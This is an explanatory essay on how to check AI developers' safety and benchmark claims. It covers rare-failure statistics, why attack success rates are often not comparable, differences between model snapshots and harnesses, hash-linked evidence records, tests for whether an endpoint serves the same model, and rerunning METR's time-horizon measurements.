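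For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

A 1% failure rate is not low for a system that many people will attack. If each attempt independently has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a rate of 1%, an outsider who makes 100 attempts therefore has a 63% chance of finding a failure. The developer's report of no failures in 300 attempts would still be accurate, but a failure found by the outsider would refute the developer's claim if it had concluded that nobody could make the model fail.

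A test can easily miss rare failures. According to Kaur, a model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of answering 520 independent prompts without a failure. To reduce that chance to 5%, testers would need almost 3,000 prompts. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000. Kaur argues that for failures that rare, developers should rely on evidence other than a test with no failures.

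A bare "0%" is less informative than "0 out of 300". *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that without a denominator and a rounding rule, readers can't be sure that a reported 0% means zero events, since 2 in 1,000 also rounds to 0%. When developers do give denominators, they can be counting different things. In the documents the paper examined, an OpenAI result counted repeated runs of one task, Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's report on Gemini counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. Readers can't put these counts into the rule of three as if they were independent attempts of the same kind. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

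An expert red-teamer may send a model a hundred messages, each based on the last reply. Because these messages form one campaign, Kaur counts them as one trial, and warns that counting them as a hundred is the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the formulas in its own favour.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the harmful prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The sets therefore do not represent ordinary use, and their designers never intended them to. It is unknown whether they represent real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

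### Why attack success rates are often not comparable

Developers and researchers often summarise red-teaming results with an attack success rate, the share of attack goals for which some attempt succeeded. They use it to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new jailbreak works better than an old one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often fail because the rates measure different things or measure them badly.

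One study reported an 89% success rate for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival attack. It allowed the rival attack one final response per harmful request. For its own attack, it sampled 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used the most successful one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two success rates are therefore weak evidence of which attack is better.

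Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repeated sampling worked without a sophisticated attack. They sent another study's 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, give or take four points. The comparison is rough because the graders were not identical, but much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of attempts.

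The requests themselves may not be harmful. One of the same 160 asked how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues also examined the ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

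Grader errors can make equally vulnerable models appear to differ. Suppose that attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and that the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, it detects 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, so the reported success rate is 46%. For the second, it detects 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60% and the model looks less safe. In a similar real case, researchers who tested Claude 2.1 noted that their graders often mistook one of its safe responses for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake with other models.

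Larger samples do not solve any of these problems, because none of them is caused by random variation. Before comparing two success rates, a reader needs to know the number of attempts per request, how the testers chose among the responses, what counted as harmful and how often the grader was wrong for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions were frequently ambiguous and that researchers often left the calculation out of their released code. Their criticism does not apply to red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible, because one good example is enough for that.

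### Saying how the result could be wrong

Developers know more than outsiders about the weak points of their own tests, so a good list of failure modes can save a checker a lot of work. Many limitations sections don't provide one. "Our results may not generalise to all settings" is true of every test, so a reader can't use it. OpenAI's caution about the absence of observed failures, in its GPT-6 Astra system card, is just as general.

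A useful statement of a failure mode names a condition, predicts its effect and describes a test. For the 94% claim, a developer might write: "We used only English prompts. We expect the model to refuse less often in languages that were rare in its training data. Outsiders can check this by translating the 400 prompts into Swahili, having a fluent speaker confirm that they are still harmful, and running them with the same settings and grading rules." If the refusal rate in Swahili turned out to be 80%, the 94% claim would still hold for English but should not be extended to Swahili.

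The predicted direction of an error matters because the same fault can make one claim too optimistic and another too cautious. If test questions leaked into the training data, a model may score higher on a test of dangerous knowledge, which makes it harder for the developer to support a claim that the model is below a danger threshold. If the leaked material was a set of harmful requests along with model refusals, the measured refusal rate may be too high, which makes it easier for the developer to support a claim that the model refuses such requests.

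A list of known failure modes should also include faults in the test software. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of AI models as penetration testers, reported that Claude Sonnet had refused 42% of the time. The researchers later audited the 91 supposed refusals and found that in every case Anthropic's service had lacked the capacity to respond. In the corrected results, none of the four models refused in 400 trials. The researchers could have stated in advance that the harness might record a server error as a refusal, which would raise the refusal rate, and that anyone with the logs could check for this by looking for error codes.

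Nine of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot discussed their limitations, but the eight influential papers that Navaie scored separately all got zero for a structured account of uncertainty. To get full marks, a paper had to list its assumptions, known unknowns and failure modes; state the remaining risk and what evidence would prove that statement wrong; and, where applicable, analyse how far the results depended on the authors' choices.

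The zeros partly reflect a demanding standard. The rubric told coders to choose the lower score when in doubt, and the eight papers were published before Navaie proposed the register. The two samples also contain different papers, so they do not show that the same authors did well on one measure and badly on the other. But the results fit a pattern in which authors describe uncertainty in general terms and leave readers to work out how to investigate it.

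Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models lead. Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. It disclosed that its own models had made the ratings, so one failure mode to test is that they gave Claude too much credit, which would make 26% too high. People who had not seen the models' ratings could check this by rating a random sample of the same work, but outsiders would need Anthropic's internal records to do so. If the people's ratings were consistently lower, the 26% figure would have to come down, but the reported rise since February could still be real if the models had overrated Claude to a similar degree in both months.

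## Identifying the exact model, test and grader

Outsiders can't check even a precisely worded claim unless they know exactly what the developer ran. To repeat the test behind the 94% refusal rate, they have to use the same model snapshot, system prompt, safeguards, sampling settings, test set version, harness, tools, grader, and grader instructions.

### How unnoticed changes alter a result

A different snapshot of a model can answer any request differently. System prompts also affect answers, and are easier to overlook. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, Claude Opus 4.6 and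 4.7 both did 3% worse on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Safeguards outside the model, such as an output filter, can also change a score.

Sampling settings determine how a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). One of them, the temperature, controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens. At a high temperature, a model that nearly always refuses a request will occasionally answer it.

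Tests have versions too. In the airline section of τ²-bench, a model plays a customer-service agent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% on this section and Opus 4.1 scored 63%. On a version that Anthropic had corrected, Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% and Opus 4.1 scored 77.9%, so Sonnet 4.5's seven-point lead disappeared. The card also gives two figures for Opus 4.5 on the original version, 67.9% in a footnote and 70.1% in a table.

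The harness includes the computers the test runs on. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, Anthropic found that tight resource limits made results unreliable by up to 13%, mainly because programs ran out of memory. It doubled the limits when failures occurred, which brought such errors below 1%. An outsider with the right model and questions but less memory would probably get a lower score. Tools can affect scores more. On a test of reading scientific figures, Opus 4.5 scored 54.9% without tools and 69.2% with an image-cropping tool and an allowance for reasoning. Anthropic changed both at once, so we can't tell how much the tool contributed.

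Matching the published settings may still not be enough to reproduce a score. Vals AI, the company behind the FinanceAgent test, scored Opus 4.5 at 55.2%. Anthropic ran the test with what it described as the same settings and got 61.07%. It reported both figures without explaining the gap. A reader can't tell whether the two runs differed in something that neither team listed or the test is noisy.

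### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on one test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. Its score reflects how few actions the model needs compared with people. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

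The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

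| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores came from different effort levels, max for the Standard harness and high for the Provider Adapter. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at max and 45 at high. Effort greatly affects the score with the Standard harness but barely changes it with the Provider Adapter. "GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" could mean anything from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the harness and effort level.

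Many readers saw a comparison that mixed the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the widely shared figures were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had printed the comparison itself. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

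OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how the official harness lowered the score of the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed a gap in the same direction.

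ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. The stronger harness is more relevant to a claim that a model is below a danger threshold, because someone trying to misuse the model would use whatever works best.

### A fixed copy of the web

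Some tests also depend on material that nobody involved controls. An AI agent that searches the live web may find different pages in November than it did in September, and someone may have posted the answers in the meantime. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for agents that research difficult questions, avoids this by making every agent search the same fixed collection of documents. *CORE* (2026), a later paper on search agents, reports that the benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 documents. Some of the documents support the answers, and others are there to mislead the agent. Fixed collections can also be much larger, and *CORE* tests agents on one with 553 million documents.

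Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents as evidence that reproducible evaluation is possible. According to Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Opus 4.5, the index belongs to BrowseComp-Plus, which tests search skill, so this example doesn't show that companies make their safety tests repeatable. But Anthropic published most of what a rerun needs, including the search settings, the grading model and the grading prompt. For some runs it used an internal search system, which it describes as having "similar but not identical performance" to the public one, so outsiders should expect slightly different scores.

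The same card shows how much a grader can affect a score. Anthropic used a different model and prompt to regrade GPT-5's answers from the benchmark's original tests, and GPT-5's score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%, a net gain of 23 questions out of 830. Anthropic found that its prompt marked fewer correct answers as wrong. Opus 4.5 also scored 72.89% under the new grading. A reader who compared that with GPT-5's old score would have seen a lead of almost three points, all due to the grader. Anthropic now publishes code for rerunning search benchmarks with a fixed grading model, although the agent searches the live web.

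### Hashes and manifests

A hash shows edits that a label such as "prompts, version 2" would not. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

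A developer could use hashes to fix the materials behind the 94% claim as follows:

1. The developer saves the prompts, harness code, settings, grading instructions and graded answers as files.
2. It computes the hash of each file and lists the file names and hashes in one more file, called a manifest.
3. It computes the hash of the manifest and prints it in the system card.
4. An outsider downloads everything, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the published ones.

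If the developer later rewords prompt 217, the prompt file's hash will no longer match the one in the manifest. If the developer then updates the manifest to hide the change, the manifest's hash will no longer match the one in the system card. Anyone with the package can therefore use the single hash in the card to detect a change to any file. The developer can also include hashes of private test questions, which commits it to those questions without revealing them.

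The files need a strict format because an extra space in one file is enough to give two files with the same numbers different hashes. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) prescribes the order of the fields, the spacing and the way to write decimals, so that each record has only one possible form.

### Hash-linked records

A manifest shows that the files are the original ones, but it doesn't connect a number in a report to the evidence for it. Alpay and Başaran made this connection for measurements of computer hardware. Each measurement has its own record. A second kind of record describes a calculation, lists the hashes of the measurements it used and gives the result. A third kind contains a number as it appears in the paper and identifies the calculation behind it. A final record, the root, lists all the numbers in the paper.

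For the refusal test, the first layer would have 400 records, each containing a prompt, the model's answer, the settings and the grade. A calculation record would list the hashes of those records and the number of refusals, 376. Another record would contain the refusal rate, 94%, and the root would point to that record.

Suppose someone changes the grade on answer 212 from "harmful" to "refusal". The record for that answer gets a new hash, so the calculation record points to a hash that no longer matches any record. If the person updates the calculation record, its hash changes too, which breaks the link from the record that holds the 94%. Repairing that link changes the root. An outsider can find the break by recomputing every hash, following every link and redoing every calculation. In Alpay and Başaran's system, this takes one pass through the archive and needs neither the original hardware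 nor a network connection.

The method works only if the outsider has an old copy of the root. A developer who controls all the records can rebuild the whole chain with the altered grade and publish a new root, and the new chain will be internally consistent. So someone else, such as a journal or a public archive that the developer can't edit, has to hold the original root.

### What a hash cannot show

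A hash can't show that the hashed file is the one the developer ran. A developer could hash one model and test another, or write 400 records for answers that no model gave, and the hashes and links would still all be correct. For an honest developer, the more likely problem is a mistake, such as running an older prompt file left on the test machine and then hashing the new one.

Even the right files can produce wrong results. Alpay and Başaran cite studies of large data centres in which about one processor core in a thousand made arithmetic errors without any warning. They therefore add a check on the arithmetic. If a machine returns matrix C as the product of A and B, a verifier picks a random vector x and tests whether A(Bx) equals Cx, apart from rounding. This takes much less work than repeating the multiplication. Each random vector exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so eight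 vectors fail to detect it at most once in 256 cases.

This check can also fail if a cheat knows the random vectors in advance. Alpay and Başaran showed that such a cheat can get a result accepted with an error half the size of the correct output. They prevent this by deriving the vectors from the claimed result. Even then, a correct product shows only that the machine multiplied A and B. An outsider needs other evidence that A contains the weights of the model named in the system card.

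### Product names, snapshots and retirement

If a developer has released a model's weights, an outsider can download them, check their hash and run them. The most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI run only on hosted services, so an outsider has to request a model by name and trust the company about which model produces the response.

Some model names can later refer to a different version of the model. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* described short names that pointed to a model's latest snapshot and were usually moved within a week of a new release. It recommended full names with dates for anyone who needed consistent behaviour. From the 4.6 generation on, Anthropic uses names without dates, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, for single fixed snapshots, and says it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing name. Short names for earlier models still point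 to the latest dated version, so an outsider has to know which generation a name belongs to before relying on it.

Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that companies update most major models continuously, so even the team that ran an experiment may be unable to reproduce it. Mossel also claims that no safeguards exist against an update before researchers repeat the experiment. Fixed snapshots are such a safeguard, provided that the company leaves them unchanged as promised and the researchers recorded the snapshot's full name. The objection still applies to results collected through a chat app or through a short model name that the company redirects to newer versions.

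Companies also retire snapshots. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail (*Model deprecations*). OpenAI labels each model as active, deprecated (still usable until a set date) or shut down. A table of shutdown dates quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists December 11, 2026 for the GPT-5 snapshot dated August 7, 2025, which gives outsiders about sixteen months to repeat a test on that version. A customer in the thread was also unsure which model the undated name gpt-5-mini would point to after its dated snapshot shut down.

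If a test's grader was itself a hosted model, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in Anthropic's search test, outsiders lose that grader when the company retires it, even if the tested model is still available. They can still re-grade the saved answers with another model, but the score may change for the same reason that GPT-5's did.

A company that keeps a retired model's weights could bring the model back. According to endoflife.date, a website that tracks when products lose support, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of publicly released models and may make past models available again. But this helps outsiders only if the company lets them run the model with the same safeguards and settings as before.

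### When the provider changes the output by accident

The same model snapshot can behave differently over time, because the software and hardware that run it also affect its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The second sometimes inserted odd characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. The third, in a compiler (software that translates code into machine instructions), sometimes made the system pick the wrong tokens.

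The model names stayed the same throughout. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company began investigating after user complaints became more frequent. It also found the compiler fault hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Such a fault could distort a safety test. The post-mortem doesn't give refusal rates, so the figures here are invented. If a model refuses 94% of harmful requests when it works properly and 80% on faulty servers, and 16% of requests reach those servers, the overall rate falls to about 91.8%. An outsider who ran the test in that hour might report that the developer had exaggerated its refusal rate. Recording the date, time and hosting service of every request would let others connect an odd result to a fault the provider later admits.

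The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 were different because they did not affect the API, which programs use to send requests directly to a model. Besides adding the instruction about length, Anthropic had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic writes that it did not at first reproduce the problems in internal use or in its evaluations. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 in February and again in late March would have tested two different systems through Claude Code, but the same system through the API with the same settings.

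### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An endpoint is an address to which programs send requests for a particular model. Outsiders can compare answers from two endpoints, or from one endpoint at two times, for signs that they come from different models. They need to compare two batches of answers because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

One way to do this is a permutation test. The outsider sends the same prompts many times to both endpoints, with the same settings, and measures how far the two batches of answers differ, such as by how much more often two answers to a prompt match when they come from the same endpoint than when they come from different ones. Then they pool the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two new batches and compute the measure again. They do this thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits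 give a difference as large as the real one, they conclude that the endpoints differ.

At the 5% significance level, the test will report a difference about 5% of the time even if the endpoints are identical. It can also miss a real difference, especially if the change is small or there are few answers. Suppose a prompt asks for heads or tails, and an update raises the share of "heads" from 50% to 60%. With 100 answers from each version, the test detects the change about 30% of the time. With 400 from each, it detects the change about 80% of the time.

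Repeated testing adds false alarms. Someone who tests an unchanged endpoint every week for a year at the 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a 0.1% level instead reduces this to about 5%. But with 400 answers from each version, the chance of detecting the change from 50% to 60% in any one test drops from 80% to about 33%.

Faults that affect only some requests are much harder to find. If the same change happened only on servers that received 16% of requests, the overall share of "heads" would rise by 1.6 points. An outsider would need about 15,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of noticing it. If the change affected only 0.8% of requests, a sample of 400 answers would include about three affected ones.

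A difference in outputs doesn't show that the provider has swapped the model. In late August 2025, the fault that inserted odd characters affected Opus 4.1 on Anthropic's own API but not on other companies' platforms. A sensitive enough test might have found that the API and Amazon's hosting service gave different answers, although both ran the same model. Changing the system prompt or temperature could also make the outputs differ.

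Finding no difference is also weak evidence, since a change may affect only requests that the outsider didn't send. A dishonest provider might also recognise the test and route it to the original model. The comparison needs a trustworthy reference. If the weights are open, the outsider can run a reference copy. If the model is closed, they have only answers from the same company's model, collected earlier or through another host. If the company tested one version and released another from the start, comparing the public endpoint with its own past answers won't reveal the substitution.

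### Evaluation Cards

Outsiders can set up a rerun more easily if every developer reports the same details in the same form. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) designed a common format after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewing evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Their system collects published results from existing databases and combines them with information about the model and the test.

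The format records more detail than the usual model, test and score. "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", for example, could refer to several different measurements. The card identifies the family of tests (MATH), the collection in which the result appeared (one by the firm Artificial Analysis), the particular test (MATH-500), the subset of questions (advanced maths) and the scoring rule (accuracy). A reader can then see whether two scores labelled "MATH" measure the same thing.

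Each card also shows whether settings needed for a rerun are missing, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or someone else ran the test, and whether results from different sources are comparable. Reuel and colleagues checked about 102,000 results for 5,816 models this way. At least one basic setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. For tests reported by both a developer and a third party, the developers' reports supplied none of these settings and the third parties' supplied 16.6%. Some missing details may be in the original documents but not in the databases, so these figures could overstate how much developers leave out.

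Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-test pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Without the settings, nobody can tell how many of those differences come from errors and how many from different harnesses or prompts. Readers have the same problem with the two FinanceAgent scores.

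A card can't include details that nobody recorded. Reuel and colleagues let evaluators leave fields empty because few people had used earlier forms that required more work. Their system also has to match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Matching them helps readers find related results, but only "gpt-4-0613" identifies a snapshot. If a report gives only "gpt-4", an outsider can't work out which version to test from a standardized name.

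## Rerunning an evaluation from published materials

An outsider who has identified the exact model, test and grader still has to get the evaluation running, then decide whether a slightly different score counts as the same result. A good reproduction package of materials and instructions for repeating a run helps with both. Some evaluators release only part of such a package. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, publishes the data and analysis code behind its time horizon, a widely quoted measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete. It keeps most of the tasks private. Outsiders have therefore been able to recompute its figures and dispute its statistics, but they can't repeat the full test.

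### What a reproduction package needs

The developer should publish a package that lets an outsider start the whole evaluation with one command, because every manual step is a chance to depart from the original procedure. The package should install fixed versions of all the software. It should include the expected result, how far a rerun may differ from it, and the likely cost and running time, so that outsiders can budget for the full run. Raw logs from the developer's run let an outsider who gets a different result look for the step where the two runs first differed. The developer should also specify where outsiders can report anything they had to change.

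*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a package with most of these parts. The paper tests a filter that checks a chatbot's answer piece by piece as it goes out to the user. The filter has to stop the piece that completes a forbidden pattern, since it can't take back text the user has already seen. Frost claims that a version that stores its progress always makes the same decisions as one that rereads the whole answer each time. Frost ran 101,653 test cases with the company's real rules and 100,345 with substitute rules written for publication, and found no disagreements between the two versions.

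One command runs the checks on a clean copy of the code. The package contains the test generators, the substitute rules and the values Frost obtained. The paper lists the software versions and the random seed, a number that makes the generators produce the same cases each time. Anyone attempting a reproduction has to return the output unedited and record every step they took that the instructions didn't mention. Even if the reproduction succeeds, this record can show that the package was incomplete, for example if an outsider had to supply a missing file to get the right answer.

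Frost calls a reproduction independent only after someone other than the author has completed it and vouched for it, and nobody had done so when the paper came out. An outside run would add a good deal of credibility because Frost founded the company that makes the filter.

The paper has two kinds of result, which need different tolerances. The number of disagreements should be exactly zero on any computer, but speed depends on the machine. The version that keeps track of its progress took a median of 30.2 milliseconds to check 16,384 characters in pieces of 64, and Frost's 25 repetitions ranged from 29.8 to 31.4. Someone using another computer would probably get a time outside that range even if everything worked. Checking how the time grows with the length of the text would be more useful. Frost estimates that doubling the length roughly doubles the time for this version and nearly quadruples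 it for the one that rereads everything. That pattern should hold on other machines much better than the exact times do.

Frost withheld the real rules because people could use them to evade the filter. An outsider who runs the public package therefore checks the method only on the substitute rules. This check doesn't show how much harmful text the real rules catch, and Frost makes no claim about that.

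### Why the same command gives different results

Frost's filter always makes the same decision on the same text, but a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. Setting the temperature to zero removes the main cause of this variation, random sampling, because the model then always picks the highest-scoring token.

Even at zero temperature, a model's answers can differ between runs because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the computer can't store the extra 1 in so large a number. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and both the batch size and the type of chip can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

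These rounding differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score. If rounding changed the choice for one token in 10,000, about 10% of 1,000-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token answers would differ somewhere. After the first different token, the model is continuing a different text, so the two answers may drift further apart.

Outsiders who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can use software that keeps the order of the arithmetic fixed whatever the batch size, though this usually makes the model run more slowly. They can't do this with a hosted model, because the provider controls the batches and the hardware.

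Agents' results vary more between runs, since a web page may change or a command may time out. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its latest results, about 1,000 runs should in theory take a day. But METR often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. A package should record every restart and the reason for it, because a team that restarted only its failed runs would raise the score without noticing.

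Graders can also be inconsistent, particularly if they are models. Outsiders can measure this separately by grading the same saved answers several times. Any change in the number of refusals then comes from the grader.

### One test on two evaluation libraries

Public evaluation libraries remove some of these differences because outsiders can use the evaluator's own harness instead of building one. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one widely used library, Inspect, and released it as open source. METR moved its tests to Inspect from Vivaria, a system it had built in 2023. It first ran the same tasks on both systems with five models, as it reported when it released version 1.1 of its time-horizon measure (METR, 2026). The figures are the task lengths, in human working time, at which each model would succeed 50% of the time.

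| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

METR had every task and full knowledge of its own methods, yet its results differed by up to about a third between two harnesses, Vivaria and Inspect. When METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, and METR concluded that these two models were probably somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts. The other three differences could have been due to chance. METR then ran three of the models on a larger set of tasks, and the gaps nearly disappeared. For example, o3 scored 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect.

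METR's comparison suggests that an ordinary change of software, rather than a serious mistake, could explain the difference if an outsider measured 6 minutes for GPT-4o where METR had published 9.2.

### Setting a tolerance from repeated runs

A developer can work out how much variation to expect by running its own package several times. Suppose it runs the refusal test on the same 400 prompts five times and gets 376, 372, 379, 374 and 378 refusals. The average is 375.8, and the standard deviation, s, is about 2.9. For one new run, the 95% tolerance is

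tolerance = t × s × √(1 + 1/R),

where R is the number of runs the developer made and t comes from a standard statistical table. The term 1/R allows for error in the developer's average. With five runs t is 2.78, so the tolerance is about 8.7 refusals either way. A rerun should give between 368 and 384 refusals, or 92% to 96%. Twenty runs with the same spread would narrow this to between 370 and 381.

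This tolerance applies only to reruns of the same prompts, where results vary less than they would with new prompts. For example, a model might always refuse 360 of the 400 prompts, never refuse 8, and refuse the other 32 half the time. It would average 376 refusals per run, with a standard deviation of 2.8. If we wrongly assumed it had a 94% chance of refusing each prompt, we would expect a standard deviation of 4.7 and might accept a faulty rerun.

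METR's published intervals would be too wide for judging a rerun, for the same reason. On the original tasks in Inspect, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 106 to 1,258 minutes. It is wide mainly because it allows for the possibility that METR had chosen different tasks, whereas a rerun uses the same ones. METR notes that these intervals overstate the variation between runs. If an outsider repeated the same tasks and got 1,000 minutes, the result would be inside the interval, but they should still look for a fault.

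The developer's repeated runs also have to include the differences an outsider will face. If the developer does all five runs in one afternoon on one server, the tolerance won't account for changes in hardware, network conditions and the provider's load. It would be better to spread the runs over several days and have a colleague do some of them on another machine, using only the written instructions.

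### What METR measures and what it publishes

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, and a model may finish the tasks much faster than a person would. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

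Version 1.1 of the test has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are very short single-step tasks, 157 come from a collection of software tasks called HCAST, and five are long machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks and takes an average of their successful times. For others, it estimates the time. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

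p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The fit produces two numbers for each model. The first is h, the 50% horizon, which is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The second is β, which controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, so its 50% horizon of 12 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

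METR has released its analysis code and the data for both versions of the test, including each task's length and whether METR timed people on the task or estimated how long it would take. Outsiders can therefore refit the curves, leave out some tasks or use a different statistical model. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that reproducing the analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, mostly to compute the confidence intervals.

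Many people have used these materials. Ududec's *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* uses a mathematical model to explain correlations in the data that the original analysis had missed. A critic argued that success fell steadily with task length only among the very short tasks. Another reader downloaded the data and removed those tasks. Average success then fell by 7.6 points each time task length doubled, compared with 7.2 when they were included, although the fitted line explained only about half of the variation instead of 83%. The critic accepted the new figures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, though, takes its numbers directly from METR, so it isn't a check on them and will repeat any mistake METR makes.

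### Do the data show what kind of growth this is?

An outside analyst used METR's public data to test two of its best-known results, the steady doubling and the 80% horizons. The analyst fitted a statistical model of the kind exam boards use, which estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, and then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. One corresponded to METR's steady doubling, two to doubling that speeds up, and one to growth that levels off.

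All four shapes fitted the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. In forecasts from the shape that levelled off, models almost never reached tasks that take people a month. METR's Kwa replied that the analyst had left out the data from before 2023, which he expected some of the shapes to fit badly. The analyst added the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

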